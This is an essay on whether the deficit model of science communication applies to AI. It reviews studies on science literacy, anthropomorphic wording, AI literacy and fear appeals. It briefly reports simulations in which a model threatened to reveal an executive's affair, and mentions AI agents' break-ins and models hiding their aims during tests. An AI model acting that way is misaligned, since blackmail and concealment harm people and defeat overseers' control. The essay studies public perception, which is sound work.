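The best-known case against the deficit model followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, after which rain deposited radioactive caesium on British hills. In May officials found lamb from the Cumbrian fells with 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, 50% above the legal limit. In June they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, restrictions across the country covered more than 4 million sheep on about 9,000 farms.

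The three-week forecast was based on experience with lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't take it up. The peaty soils of the fells don't bind it nearly as well, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass. Some farms were still under restrictions 25 years later.

The sociologist Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), examined how the Cumbrian farmers responded to the scientists' advice. The scientists, who knew little about hill farming, ran a field experiment on sheep confined to a plot of land. The farmers knew little about caesium, but they warned that the experiment would not reveal much about animals that normally roam the open fell. The scientists ignored them. Wynne concluded that whether people accept scientific advice depends on how far they trust the institutions giving it, and that this trust depends on people's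 relationships and identities.

In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education reviewer doubted that the case had much to do with anyone's social identity. A simpler explanation is that the official forecast was wrong and the farmers noticed. If so, the farmers' distrust was good judgement, and a clearer leaflet would still have given them the wrong forecast.

Wynne's study is good evidence that experts can lack knowledge that laypeople have. It doesn't show how often this happens, because it concerns one episode that went unusually badly. It also doesn't show that people reject accurate information from experts, since the farmers received no accurate information on the point that mattered most to them.

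### Does knowing more science make people more favourable to it?

To find out whether the pattern holds more widely, Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, reanalysed 193 national surveys from 40 countries. They worked from the raw answers instead of published results, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find something. For each survey they fitted an equation of this form:

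attitude = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × knowledge + *b*₂ × gender + *b*₃ × age + *b*₄ × education + error

The number *b*₁ describes how attitudes differ with knowledge among people alike in gender, age and education. On average it was 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a very strong one. On this estimate, someone who beats about 84 in every 100 people on the quiz but is otherwise average would view science more favourably than about 53 in every 100 people, compared with 50 for someone with an average quiz score.

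The figure depended heavily on the subject. It was 0.14 for general knowledge and attitudes to science as a whole, but close to zero for general knowledge and attitudes to GM food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to GM food better, at about 0.07. It seems to help if the facts people know are about the thing they are judging.

People with more general knowledge tended to have slightly less favourable attitudes to environmental science. But one of the questions was whether modern science would solve our environmental problems "with little change to our way of life", and a well-informed person or an environmental scientist could easily disagree with that. These surveys mostly measured whether people were favourable to science, which is different from whether they agreed with experts.

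The relationship is weak but very consistent. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found that people who knew more science had more positive attitudes to it in all but one of 144 countries. Neither study can establish why. Learning science might make people like it, but people who already like science also read more about it. Allum and colleagues deliberately offered no causal explanation, so citing their figure of 0.08 as proof that teaching people facts doesn't work goes beyond what they claimed.

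### Why well-informed people can be further apart

Climate change seems a good subject on which to test the deficit model, because scientists broadly agree that it is dangerous. If ignorance explains why some people aren't worried, those who understand science best should worry most. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They also gave them a science quiz and fourteen mathematical problems. (A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? It costs 5 cents, though many people say 10.)

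People with higher quiz scores or greater mathematical ability were very slightly less worried. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with quiz score and −0.09 with mathematical ability, where 0 means no relationship.

People's values mattered far more than their knowledge of science and mathematics. Kahan and his colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements about inequality and the role of government. Those who favoured both social hierarchy and individual self-reliance rated the climate risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. Higher combined scores for science and mathematics went with slightly more worry among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the individualists (−0.12), so the gap between the two groups was widest among the people with the highest scores. The researchers found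 the same pattern for nuclear power.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that both groups are behaving sensibly as individuals. One person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can greatly affect that person's friendships. Friends may shun an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. People who reason well are also good at finding reasons to believe what their friends believe.

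That explanation fits the data, but the survey didn't test it directly, and the researchers asked for experiments that would. The study gave nobody new information about the climate, so it can't show that informing people increases their disagreement. The quiz covered electrons and antibiotics, not greenhouse gases. The correlations within each group were also small, and the gap of more than four points between the groups had other causes.

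In a Yale University press release, *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012), Kahan said that more information could still help, as long as no group felt that accepting the evidence meant betraying its own side. He and his colleagues recommended using communicators from different cultural backgrounds.

### Which facts change minds?

In the summer of 2026, Besley and Yeo argued in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* that researchers had drawn too broad a lesson from results like these. They say the evidence shows only that textbook knowledge is weakly related to being pro-science. Other kinds of information, they argue, can change what people believe and feel, even when the communication is one-way. These include information about risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, what the listener is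 able to do, and whether the speaker deserves trust.

For example, an explanation of how antibodies work probably won't settle a parent's decision about whether to vaccinate a child. Comparing the chance of a serious side effect with the chance of serious harm from the disease is much more likely to. Bodmer's group had made a similar point about the whooping-cough vaccine when they asked for people to learn more about risk, not only biology.

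In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read five headlines about extinction came to think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, even though nobody discussed anything with them or asked about their values. So one-way messages can change opinions about AI, at least for a few minutes. Whether they bring people closer to the experts depends on what the experts think.

### What counts as dialogue?

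In the *dialogue model*, publics and experts exchange views, and the public's knowledge and values can change the question asked. Researchers divide up the alternatives to one-way communication in various ways. *Scientists’ deficit perception of the public impedes their behavioral intentions to correct*, for instance, describes a scheme by Trench that separates dialogue from fuller participation. In practice, people use the word "dialogue" for arrangements that give the public very different amounts of power. With the Cumbrian farmers, officials could have tried any of these:

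- Consultation: officials ask farmers how the ban affects them, read the answers and decide alone.
- Two-way exchange: farmers and scientists question each other. The farmers learn what caesium does, the scientists learn how sheep graze, and the scientists redesign their experiment.
- Participation in decisions: farmers help to decide which land the ban covers and how long it lasts.

Consultation can bring out facts that officials lack, but officials don't have to act on them. In an exchange, experts can also discover that they have been asking the wrong question. Only participation guarantees the public any say in what happens next. It also gives the public a share of the blame, and it could lead to worse decisions if participants understand the subject poorly.

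### Is dialogue the deficit model in disguise?

Many organisations adopted the word "dialogue" without changing much else. *Public engagement with science*, a 2021 review, reports a recurring worry that deficit thinking survives under the language of engagement, and that scientists still treat citizens as empty vessels to fill. An organiser who judges a discussion a success because people leave more favourable to the technology is still treating it as a lecture.

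Scientists can believe in both models at once. *Safe and Sound?* reports interviews with scientists who work on new biotechnologies. They liked dialogue and thought it democratic, but some also assumed that the public underestimates the benefits of biotechnology and that people would be more accepting if they knew more.

A British experiment illustrates two other complaints, that dialogue reaches few people and changes little. In 2003 the government sponsored a national debate about GM crops called *GM Nation?* The organisers held hundreds of meetings and received about 37,000 questionnaires, fewer than one for every thousand adults. Participants were self-selected, and most were hostile to GM crops. The government still approved a variety of GM maize in principle the following year, although the manufacturer soon abandoned it.

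The organisers also held small discussion groups with people who hadn't volunteered for the debate. As these people learned more, they saw more possible benefits in medicine and for poor countries, but their worries about GM crops hardened overall. Under the deficit model, their worries should have eased.

A dialogue with few participants can still be worthwhile if it has influence, just as a jury needs only twelve members because its verdict counts. When a dialogue is small and has no influence, almost nobody benefits except the participants. A one-way message on television may do more good, since it reaches millions of people, provided it tells them something true and useful that they didn't know. Besley and Yeo are right that telling people things is sometimes the sensible choice.

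### Why the deficit model survives

In *Science for Society* (2026), a successor to Bodmer's 1985 report, the Royal Society says that public engagement has shifted dramatically towards two-way exchange, but that many of the problems from 1985 still feel relevant. Bodmer writes in his preface to the new report that the original had an impact "beyond all expectations" (quoted in Donald, 2026, *Science, Society and Responsibility*).

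*The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) gives four reasons why scientists keep returning to the deficit model. Their training teaches them to change their minds when the evidence changes, so they expect everyone else to do the same. They rarely study communication or social science. Many think of "the public" as a group they don't belong to. Finally, the model suits governments, because nearly every politician can support teaching people more science, while it is hard to budget for rebuilding trust.

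The evidence for these reasons is weaker than the argument for them. Simis and her colleagues surveyed 254 academics at one American university, about a fifth of those they had approached. Scientists who thought more highly of social science were slightly less inclined to the deficit model. Together, all the factors the researchers measured, including religion, politics and discipline, explained less than 7% of the differences in respondents' support for the model.

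They also asked scientists what came to mind when they heard the words "the public". Three-quarters of the comments described other people, and 18% were negative as well. One scientist wrote that most people are idiots. The correlations between scientists' views of the public and their views of the deficit model weren't statistically significant, according to a note at the end of the article, although the abstract describes the two as closely tied.

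The explanation about policy isn't based on a survey, but it may be the most useful one for AI. A government can teach about AI in schools without deciding whether to restrict the companies that build it. Simis and colleagues also notice that their own advice relies on the deficit model. They want scientists to take communication courses so that they will abandon the model, but this advice assumes that scientists hold the wrong view because they lack information.

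### Two missing facts about AI

Both messages about AI can work as deficit messages. Someone who gives the deflationary message may think people are too frightened, or too trusting, because they don't know that AI has no mind. Someone who warns of catastrophe may think people are too calm because they don't know that AI could kill them. The Raspberry Pi Foundation comes close to the first view in its guidance, where it attributes some fears to the belief that machines think. Dan Hendrycks came close to the second when he said that the public deserved to know the stakes. People who hold either view expect a listener who learns the missing fact to end up about as worried as they are.

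The polls suggest that many Americans already think AI probably feels nothing and worry about extinction anyway. Telling them that AI feels nothing, or that some experts fear extinction, mostly repeats what they think.

People may not see how the two facts fit together, because many believe that an AI would need experiences to do a job such as judging. Explaining that a system can do difficult things without feeling anything would address that misunderstanding directly. Going by Allum and colleagues' results, it should also help more than a general lesson on statistics, because it is about what listeners are judging.

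Supplying facts about AI could also bring people closer to one group of experts on one question while moving them away on another. A person might correctly learn that chatbots predict tokens, wrongly infer that AI can never do much, and become more confident about both. Someone else might hear of a real break-in by AI agents and conclude that AI must be conscious and angry. A quiz on the fact itself would give both of them full marks. (Researchers who study AI literacy face this problem when they decide which questions to ask.)

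Trust also matters. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, who are among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe. But people who reassure the public can lose trust too. Officials promised Wynne's farmers three weeks, and everyone saw the promise fail. People who reassure the public by listing what AI can't do are taking the same risk, because a listener who remembers the last list that went out of date has good reason to doubt the next. People who warn of disaster run the same risk when they name a date for it.

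Kahan's results also raise the possibility that explaining AI could make Americans disagree more. Liberals have become more worried about extinction since 2023, while conservatives have not. If worry about AI becomes a sign of which political side someone is on, people who know a lot about AI may use that knowledge to defend their side's view. For example, a liberal could cite the latest break-in, and a conservative could explain that the system only predicts words. This hasn't clearly happened yet, since majorities of both Trump and Harris voters still see at least a moderate risk. A pollster could check by testing people's knowledge of AI and seeing whether the gap in worry between the parties is wider among those who know most.

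### What if the experts disagree?

The deficit model makes most sense when experts agree with each other and the public disagrees with them. Climate scientists have a broad consensus to communicate, but AI experts agree more on some questions than on others.

| Question | Do specialists agree? | What a speaker can honestly supply |
|---|---|---|
| How does a language model produce text? | Yes, on the basic mechanism | The explanation |
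| Does any AI have experiences now? | Mostly, that it probably doesn't | The common view, and how sure people are |
| Could AI cause a catastrophe? | No | The main arguments, and why specialists differ |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No, and it isn't a purely technical question | The choices, and who would bear the risk |

Evan Hubinger is far more worried about catastrophe than Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are, but all three know how language models work, so neither side could persuade the other by explaining it.

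Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the average may be a number that none of them believes. Suppose half of all specialists put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other half put it at 19%. The average is 10%. A listener who moves from 5% to 10% has moved closer to the pessimists and further from the optimists, so the question of whether she is now "closer to the experts" has no useful answer.

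A speaker could still truthfully tell her that the experts disagree, which she may not know. But each side can easily make it sound as if the experts agree with it. One can point to the famous scientists who signed the extinction statement, and the other to the linguists and computer scientists who call the evidence thin. If she hears only one list, she will think there is a consensus, and if she later comes across the other, she may stop trusting whoever gave her the first. It is safer to explain what the experts disagree about, such as whether people could take back control from a system that had begun to misuse its access.

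It is also unclear who the experts are. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics partly about how quickly institutions will hand over important decisions to AI. An engineer at an AI company has no special knowledge of that. Someone who runs a hospital might, because she knows how long it took to introduce the last computer system and which safety checks people skip when they are busy. Like the farmers, she knows something about the place the experts' forecast describes. But she probably can't judge whether a model is hiding its aims during a test, and the public does depend on specialists for that.

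People who agreed completely about the danger would still have to decide whether to accept it. If every specialist put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, one person might accept that for the sake of new medicines, and another might think it monstrous to gamble with everyone's life. Bodmer's group observed that some parents will accept a one-in-ten chance of having a child with a genetic disorder, while a one-in-100,000 chance of harm from a vaccine alarms many others. Those parents may understand the odds, but they also care about what they stand to gain and whether they chose the risk themselves.

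Dialogue suits this kind of question better than a lecture, and several groups have set up citizens' panels on AI to try it. People who know nothing about neural networks can still say what risks they would accept and for whose benefit, and an AI researcher's opinion on that deserves no more weight than theirs. Dialogue can't establish the probability of a catastrophe, which the specialists don't know either.

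## Does describing AI as a machine change how people judge its dangers?

Suppose a journalist has written "The model understood the question and decided to refuse." Someone who would rather describe AI as a machine could do at least three things about it:

- Change the words: "The model processed the question and output a refusal."
- Explain the mechanism: "The model gave every possible next word a probability and picked one, over and over, and its training had made a refusal likely."
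- Assert that there is nothing more to it: "It's just statistics. Nothing in there understands or decides anything."

Changing the words used to describe a model teaches readers nothing about how it works. Explaining the mechanism does, but leaves them to decide what follows from it. Only the assertion that AI is "just statistics" gives them a conclusion, and it is the strongest form of the deflationary message. Researchers have run careful experiments on wording and on explaining the mechanism, but the results are not direct evidence about how this assertion affects readers.

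### Explaining how a language model works

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of the effect of explaining the mechanism, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults who knew little about AI to watch one of three short videos, or none. The videos were modelled on Dennett's three stances and had the same narrator, the same introduction and much the same passage on how models learn from text.

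In the machine video, the narrator explains next-word prediction with the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the…", which a model might continue with "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covers what chatbots are good for and how to word a request. In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a language model with talking to a close friend who truly cares about you, and the model appears as a robot instead of a box.

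All participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Chen's team used factor analysis, the method Slovic used on hazards, and found that the capacities fell into three groups: cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average after the machine video, the tool video or none |
|---|---|---|
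| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video made people attribute more of a mind to language models, even when the researchers left out the five capacities its narrator had mentioned. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference. The emotional ratings could hardly have fallen, since people who hadn't seen the companion video gave an average of 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. The cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall but didn't. However, the cognitive capacities include doing computations and remembering things, which people can attribute to a machine without thinking it has a mind.

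Having intentions is the capacity that matters most to the catastrophe warning. People's ratings of it correlated with their ratings of free will and self-awareness, so it was placed in the emotional group. That suggests they took "intentions" to mean something in a conscious mind. Behavioural agency requires much less, and someone could rate a chess program 1 out of 7 for intentions while fully expecting it to try to win. Even a video that did lower these ratings might therefore leave viewers just as ready to believe that AI could pursue a harmful goal.

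The machine video did make people feel warmer towards language models (4.98 out of 7, against 4.48 for people who watched nothing) and more confident of getting a model to do what they wanted. Chen and colleagues didn't ask about danger, so these ratings are the closest the study comes to measuring fear. They aren't very close, because someone can feel warmly towards a chatbot and still worry about what its successors might do.

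Trust was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31). The companion video described AI in the most human-like way and produced the strongest belief that AI has a mind. This is the opposite of what critics of human-like descriptions often fear, which is that such descriptions make people trust machines too much.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had the same effect. They also measured how much people relied on a model's answers. Participants answered eight obscure questions, such as whether you can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction, such as saying that diving there is possible and then that the authorities have banned it.

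People agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time whichever video they had seen, but the machine video seems to have made its viewers more alert to contradictions. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% among participants as a whole. This is somewhat encouraging for teachers who explain next-word prediction, since their pupils may get better at spotting bad answers without becoming suspicious of every answer.

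Using Theta may itself have lowered people's view of language models' cognitive abilities. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who rated language models after working through the questions gave them lower cognitive scores than those who rated them beforehand (5.41 against 5.83). The difference was similar among those who had seen the tool video. These comparisons were exploratory, and the effect didn't appear across all participants, so it may not hold up. If it does, seeing a machine make mistakes could lower people's view of its cognitive abilities more than hearing how it works.

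A more hands-on lesson had a similarly mixed result. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people role-played a language model going through its training, while 133 others did a different activity. The role-players scored higher on AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4), meaning knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and where they fail. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups. Both activities covered AI's limitations, which may explain the fall better than anything people learned about training.

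### Do human-like words make AI seem more dangerous?

The Raspberry Pi Foundation discourages describing AI in human terms partly because it expects such descriptions to add to people's fears. If it is right, people who read descriptions that avoid those terms should be less afraid.

Emily Bender helped run an early test of how much human-like descriptions of AI matter, though it measured trust instead of fear. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two drones. They described one product in each pair in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, swapped the descriptions for different participants, and asked which product people would trust more. Across 954 participants, people choosing for themselves split almost evenly, picking the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the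 plain one 2,441 times.

The results varied by product. People trusted the personal assistants more when the descriptions were human-like. For the drones, they preferred plain descriptions in one round of the study, but not in the next, which used a different kind of human-like wording. The answers are also hard to interpret because participants had to choose one product, and some who distrusted both picked the one that could do less damage. Trust is also a poor measure of fear, since a person may think chatbots are unreliable but harmless, or find them reliable and still fear what comes next.

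Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about danger more directly. Between January and May 2026 they had Americans without a computing background read seven or eight pages of articles, and kept the 815 who did well enough on a comprehension test. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems (programs that suggest films and products), in either human-like or plain wording. A fifth group read warnings about AI.

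The human-like version of one article states that nobody fully understands how language models "think", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Keeping the same unsettling fact in both versions is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the wording, but someone trying to demystify AI would probably leave that fact out or follow it with reassurance.

#### What a Bayes factor measures

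An ordinary significance test can provide evidence that wording makes a difference, but a failure to find one might only mean that the study was too small. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which can count in favour of "no difference" as well as against it:

Bayes factor for no effect = probability of these results if there is no effect ÷ probability of these results if there is one

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads three times in four. Getting five heads in ten tosses is about 4.2 times as probable with the fair coin, so the Bayes factor for fairness is 4.2. Six heads would give a factor of only 1.4, which is very weak evidence. Hou's team counted a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and between one-third and 3 as inconclusive.

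The answer also depends on the size of the effect you compare with "no effect". If a weighted coin landed heads 55% of the time, you could hardly tell it from a fair one in ten tosses. For questions with five-point answers, Hou's team assumed that any effect would typically be around half a point or less. A Bayes factor in favour of "no effect" is therefore good evidence against an effect of half a point, but much weaker evidence against an effect of a tenth of a point.

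#### Losing control of AI

The questions closest to the catastrophe warning were about loss of control. People rated their agreement with three statements before reading and three different ones afterwards. The table gives the averages, which Hou's team rounded.

| What people read | Readers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
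| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Warnings | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group, even among the people who read the warnings, but the statements they were judging had also changed. Beforehand, people judged mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, including that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Fewer people agree with stronger statements, so the drop doesn't show that anyone became less worried. We can still compare the groups with each other because they all saw the same statements.

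The Bayes factor in favour of no effect of wording was 7.14 for both technologies together, 4.88 for recommendation systems alone, and an inconclusive 1.94 for language models alone. The pooled result is so clear partly because the two small differences went in opposite directions. With human-like wording, agreement fell by 0.12 points less when the subject was language models and by 0.06 points more when it was recommendation systems.

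The deflationary message is mostly about language models, so the inconclusive result for them is the relevant one. It is in the direction the Raspberry Pi Foundation would expect. Based on the published P value of 0.12, the true difference is probably between zero and a quarter of a point. Plain wording might therefore make people slightly less afraid of losing control of language models, but a large immediate effect is unlikely.

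The topic people read about seems to have mattered more than the wording. All four groups that read explanations began at about the same level, but those who read about language models finished nearly 0.4 points higher than those who read about recommendation systems. Hou's team didn't test this difference, but it is about three times as large as the biggest difference due to wording. People asked about "AI" may well think of whichever AI they last heard about. A teacher who introduces the subject with film recommendations could leave pupils less worried than one who starts with chatbots, even if neither says that AI is just statistics.

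Human-like wording had little effect on most other opinions either. Many critics worry that phrases like "the AI decided" excuse the companies that built it. In Hou's study, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. When results for the two technologies were pooled, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on the ranking of any of the three. The same was true of people's confidence in safety testing and their view of AI's effect on society. But people took part in a single sitting, so the study doesn't rule out a gradual effect.

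### What changed after people read warnings

The 97 people who read warnings got extracts from three published articles, in their original wording. The articles were the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* report on Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which its model threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

In one of the five groups, people's ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The questions about testing differed before and after, but confidence rose in the other four groups, so the change in questions can't explain the fall. These results also make the findings on wording more convincing, because they show that a few pages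 can change people's answers and that the questionnaire can detect the change.

On loss of control, the Bayes factor in favour of a change was 0.68, which is inconclusive. But Hou and colleagues tested only whether the warning group's average had moved from its starting point, and the stronger statements had lowered every group's average, the warning group's least. Comparing the groups suggests that the warnings did make people more worried about losing control than the explanations did. Judging from the published averages and P values, the gap of nearly 0.6 points between the warning group and those who read about recommendation systems is much too large to be due to chance. The gap with those who read about language models is about 0.2 points and less certain.

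Hou's team also tested whether people had started to describe AI in human terms. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot, and a language model counted phrases such as "the AI thinks". The researchers report "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after the warnings. But their Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the standard in their own appendix. The appendix tables omit the writing task, so readers can't use them to check whether the number or the description is wrong. The pictures shown before and after reading also differed, which could account for some of the increase. For now, it is safest to treat the result as inconclusive. If later studies confirm it, people who warn of catastrophe may be spreading the language that educators are trying to discourage.

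### Do people who know more about AI fear it less?

AI seems less magical to people who understand it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports that people who scored lower on quizzes about AI were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and were also keener to use AI.

The researchers think low scorers are keener on AI because it seems magical to them. A program that predicts whether a joke is funny will amaze you if you suppose this takes a sense of humour, but less so if you know it can be done by finding patterns in other people's reactions. As this explanation predicts, low scorers were no keener on AI for tasks that don't seem to need anything distinctively human, and high scorers were actually keener on it for those tasks.

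In a study of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who find AI magical and want to use it also tend to fear it more. People who scored lower on a 17-question quiz about AI were more afraid, on a scale that included the fear that AI "will turn against humans", even though they thought AI less capable. These results fit poorly with the assumption that people fear AI because they overestimate it.

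The link with fear was weak. Each extra correct answer went with a fear score 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale, so someone with five more correct answers would score about half a point lower. We also don't know whether the knowledge reduced the fear. In another of the studies, people who did well on the AI quiz also tended to do well on a test of general knowledge, and people with more general knowledge may differ from others in other ways that affect their fear.

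What the quiz asks also matters. The Future of Life Institute's survey included some alarming facts about what AI can do, and people who knew more were more concerned. Someone could know a lot about how networks learn and little about what they have done, or the reverse, so AI literacy might reduce fear when a quiz tests one kind of knowledge but not when it tests the other.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026) narrowed the finding about keenness in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, a reanalysis of the study in which Tully's team asked 401 people how often they used five kinds of AI tool. The link between lower quiz scores and use was strong for image generators, design services, health apps and productivity tools. The odds of having tried one were about a third lower for people who scored one standard deviation higher. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was close to zero in the main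 analysis but reappeared in some versions that adjusted for a different set of traits. The reanalysis doesn't address fear or the idea that AI seems magical, but it makes the study shaky evidence about chatbots, which are the focus of most public argument about AI.

Studies of students usually find that those who know more about AI are less anxious about it. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* reports this pattern, as does *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* among trainee teachers. In *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students*, those who had taken AI courses were less likely to be highly anxious about AI. The courses may have helped, or students who dread AI may not sign up for them.

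"AI anxiety" in this kind of research is a broader and more everyday thing than fear of extinction. *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* lists four parts:

- anxiety about having to learn to use AI
- anxiety about losing one's job to it
- "AI configuration" anxiety, which is roughly unease about human-like machines
- "sociotechnical blindness", which is roughly worrying about AI while forgetting the people who build and run it

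A nurse who stops worrying that she won't be able to work the new software will score lower, whatever she thinks about superintelligence.

### What happens to fear during a course?

Measuring the same students before and after a course avoids some of these problems, but few researchers seem to have done it. *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course* did so with 34 trainee teachers who used AI in a course on preparing projects. Their average anxiety was 3.69 before and 3.74 after, and none of the four parts of the anxiety measure changed clearly. With so few students, the study could have missed a rise or fall of about a third of a point. Using AI in a course also isn't the same as being taught how it works.

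Interview evidence is more encouraging. *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) quotes a student who said afterwards that "understanding it has made me fear it less". But the students had mostly feared for their careers, and they felt better because they no longer thought AI could take over their field. Their relief therefore depended on a belief about AI's limits that could become outdated.

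*Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025) describes a course in which students were asked at the end whether they felt less intimidated by machine learning. Their answers are reliable only if they remembered how intimidated they were at the start and weren't trying to please the teacher. Even then, being intimidated by the mathematics of machine learning is different from fearing what it might do to the world.

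No one seems to have asked the students in these courses, before or after, how likely they thought a catastrophe was. An instructor could do this by adding one question to the first and last lessons, and would learn more by also asking a similar class that hadn't taken the course yet.

### Has anyone tested both messages together?

Hou's questions about loss of control come closest to testing whether wording changes beliefs about catastrophe, but they cover outcomes far less severe than extinction. Researchers have tested whether explaining how AI works changes people's views of its mind, their trust in it and their reliance on its answers, but apparently not whether it changes their fear of catastrophe. Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which some people are told that AI is *just* statistics and then asked how dangerous they think it is.

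The assertion that AI has no mind might well have an effect that the other two lack, since many people think a mind would make AI more dangerous. Chen's machine video doesn't go as far as making that assertion. Its narrator lets viewers decide whether AI has a mind, and at the end calls language models computer programs that are transforming society.

There also seems to be no study that gave the same people both messages and measured how one changed their response to the other. Hou's fifth group read only warnings, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about dangers or benefits but not about what AI is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of one event at Harvard, with no comparison group. Chen and colleagues point out that people constantly encounter contradictory messages about AI, and that it is unclear which would influence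 them more.

An experiment on this would need at least four groups: people who hear that AI is just statistics, people who hear the warning, people who hear both, and people who hear neither. Suppose the warning raises worry by 0.4 points among people who hear nothing else, but by only 0.1 among those who have just heard that AI is statistics. The statistics message would then have removed three-quarters of the warning's effect. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size, so the experiment would need to be large. It should also vary the order of the messages, because people might take the statistics message as background if they hear it first, but as an answer to the warning if they hear it second.

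## What do catastrophe warnings do to the people who hear them?

Hearing that AI could kill everyone makes people more afraid of it, at least briefly. Hoes and Gilardi reported this effect, as did *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. An older study, described in *Paper Summary*, tested various media items on 500 Americans and Dutch people. Awareness of the danger rose in 26% to 64% of them, depending on the item. However, the study counted anyone whose awareness fell as unaffected, so some of the rises may be random changes in people's answers.

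Most people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe want listeners to act on the warning, by supporting laws, voting or putting pressure on companies. Psychologists have studied for decades, mostly in health research, whether frightening people gets them to act.

### Does fear make people act or look away?

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, sets out a model of how people respond to frightening messages. Suppose a homeowner gets a leaflet about radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses and cause lung cancer.

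1. She judges the threat. How bad is it, and could it happen to her? If the threat seems small, she ignores the leaflet.
2. If it frightens her, she judges *efficacy*, meaning whether some action would reduce the threat and whether she is able to take it. Would a fan under the floor remove the gas, and can she afford one?
3. If the answer is yes, she deals with the danger by buying a fan. If it is no, she deals with her fear instead. She may throw the leaflet away, decide that scientists exaggerate, or get angry with whoever sent it.

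If Witte was right, a terrifying warning that offers no remedy could be worse than no warning. Extinction by AI is about as large as a threat can be, and Ron Theusch, the truck driver, told reporters there was nothing he could do to control AI.

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested this idea and others in *Appealing to Fear*, which combined the results of 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. They compared people who got a frightening message with people who got a milder one or none, using this measure:

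*d* = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The average *d* for attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was 0.29, a modest but real effect. This means a typical person in the frightened group scored higher than about 61 in every 100 people in the comparison group. If there were no effect, the figure would be 50.

Frightening messages had roughly twice the effect when they also told people what they could do. But messages without such advice still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and her colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people reliably backfired. So Witte seems to have been right that efficacy helps, but people don't usually reject a message because it offers no remedy.

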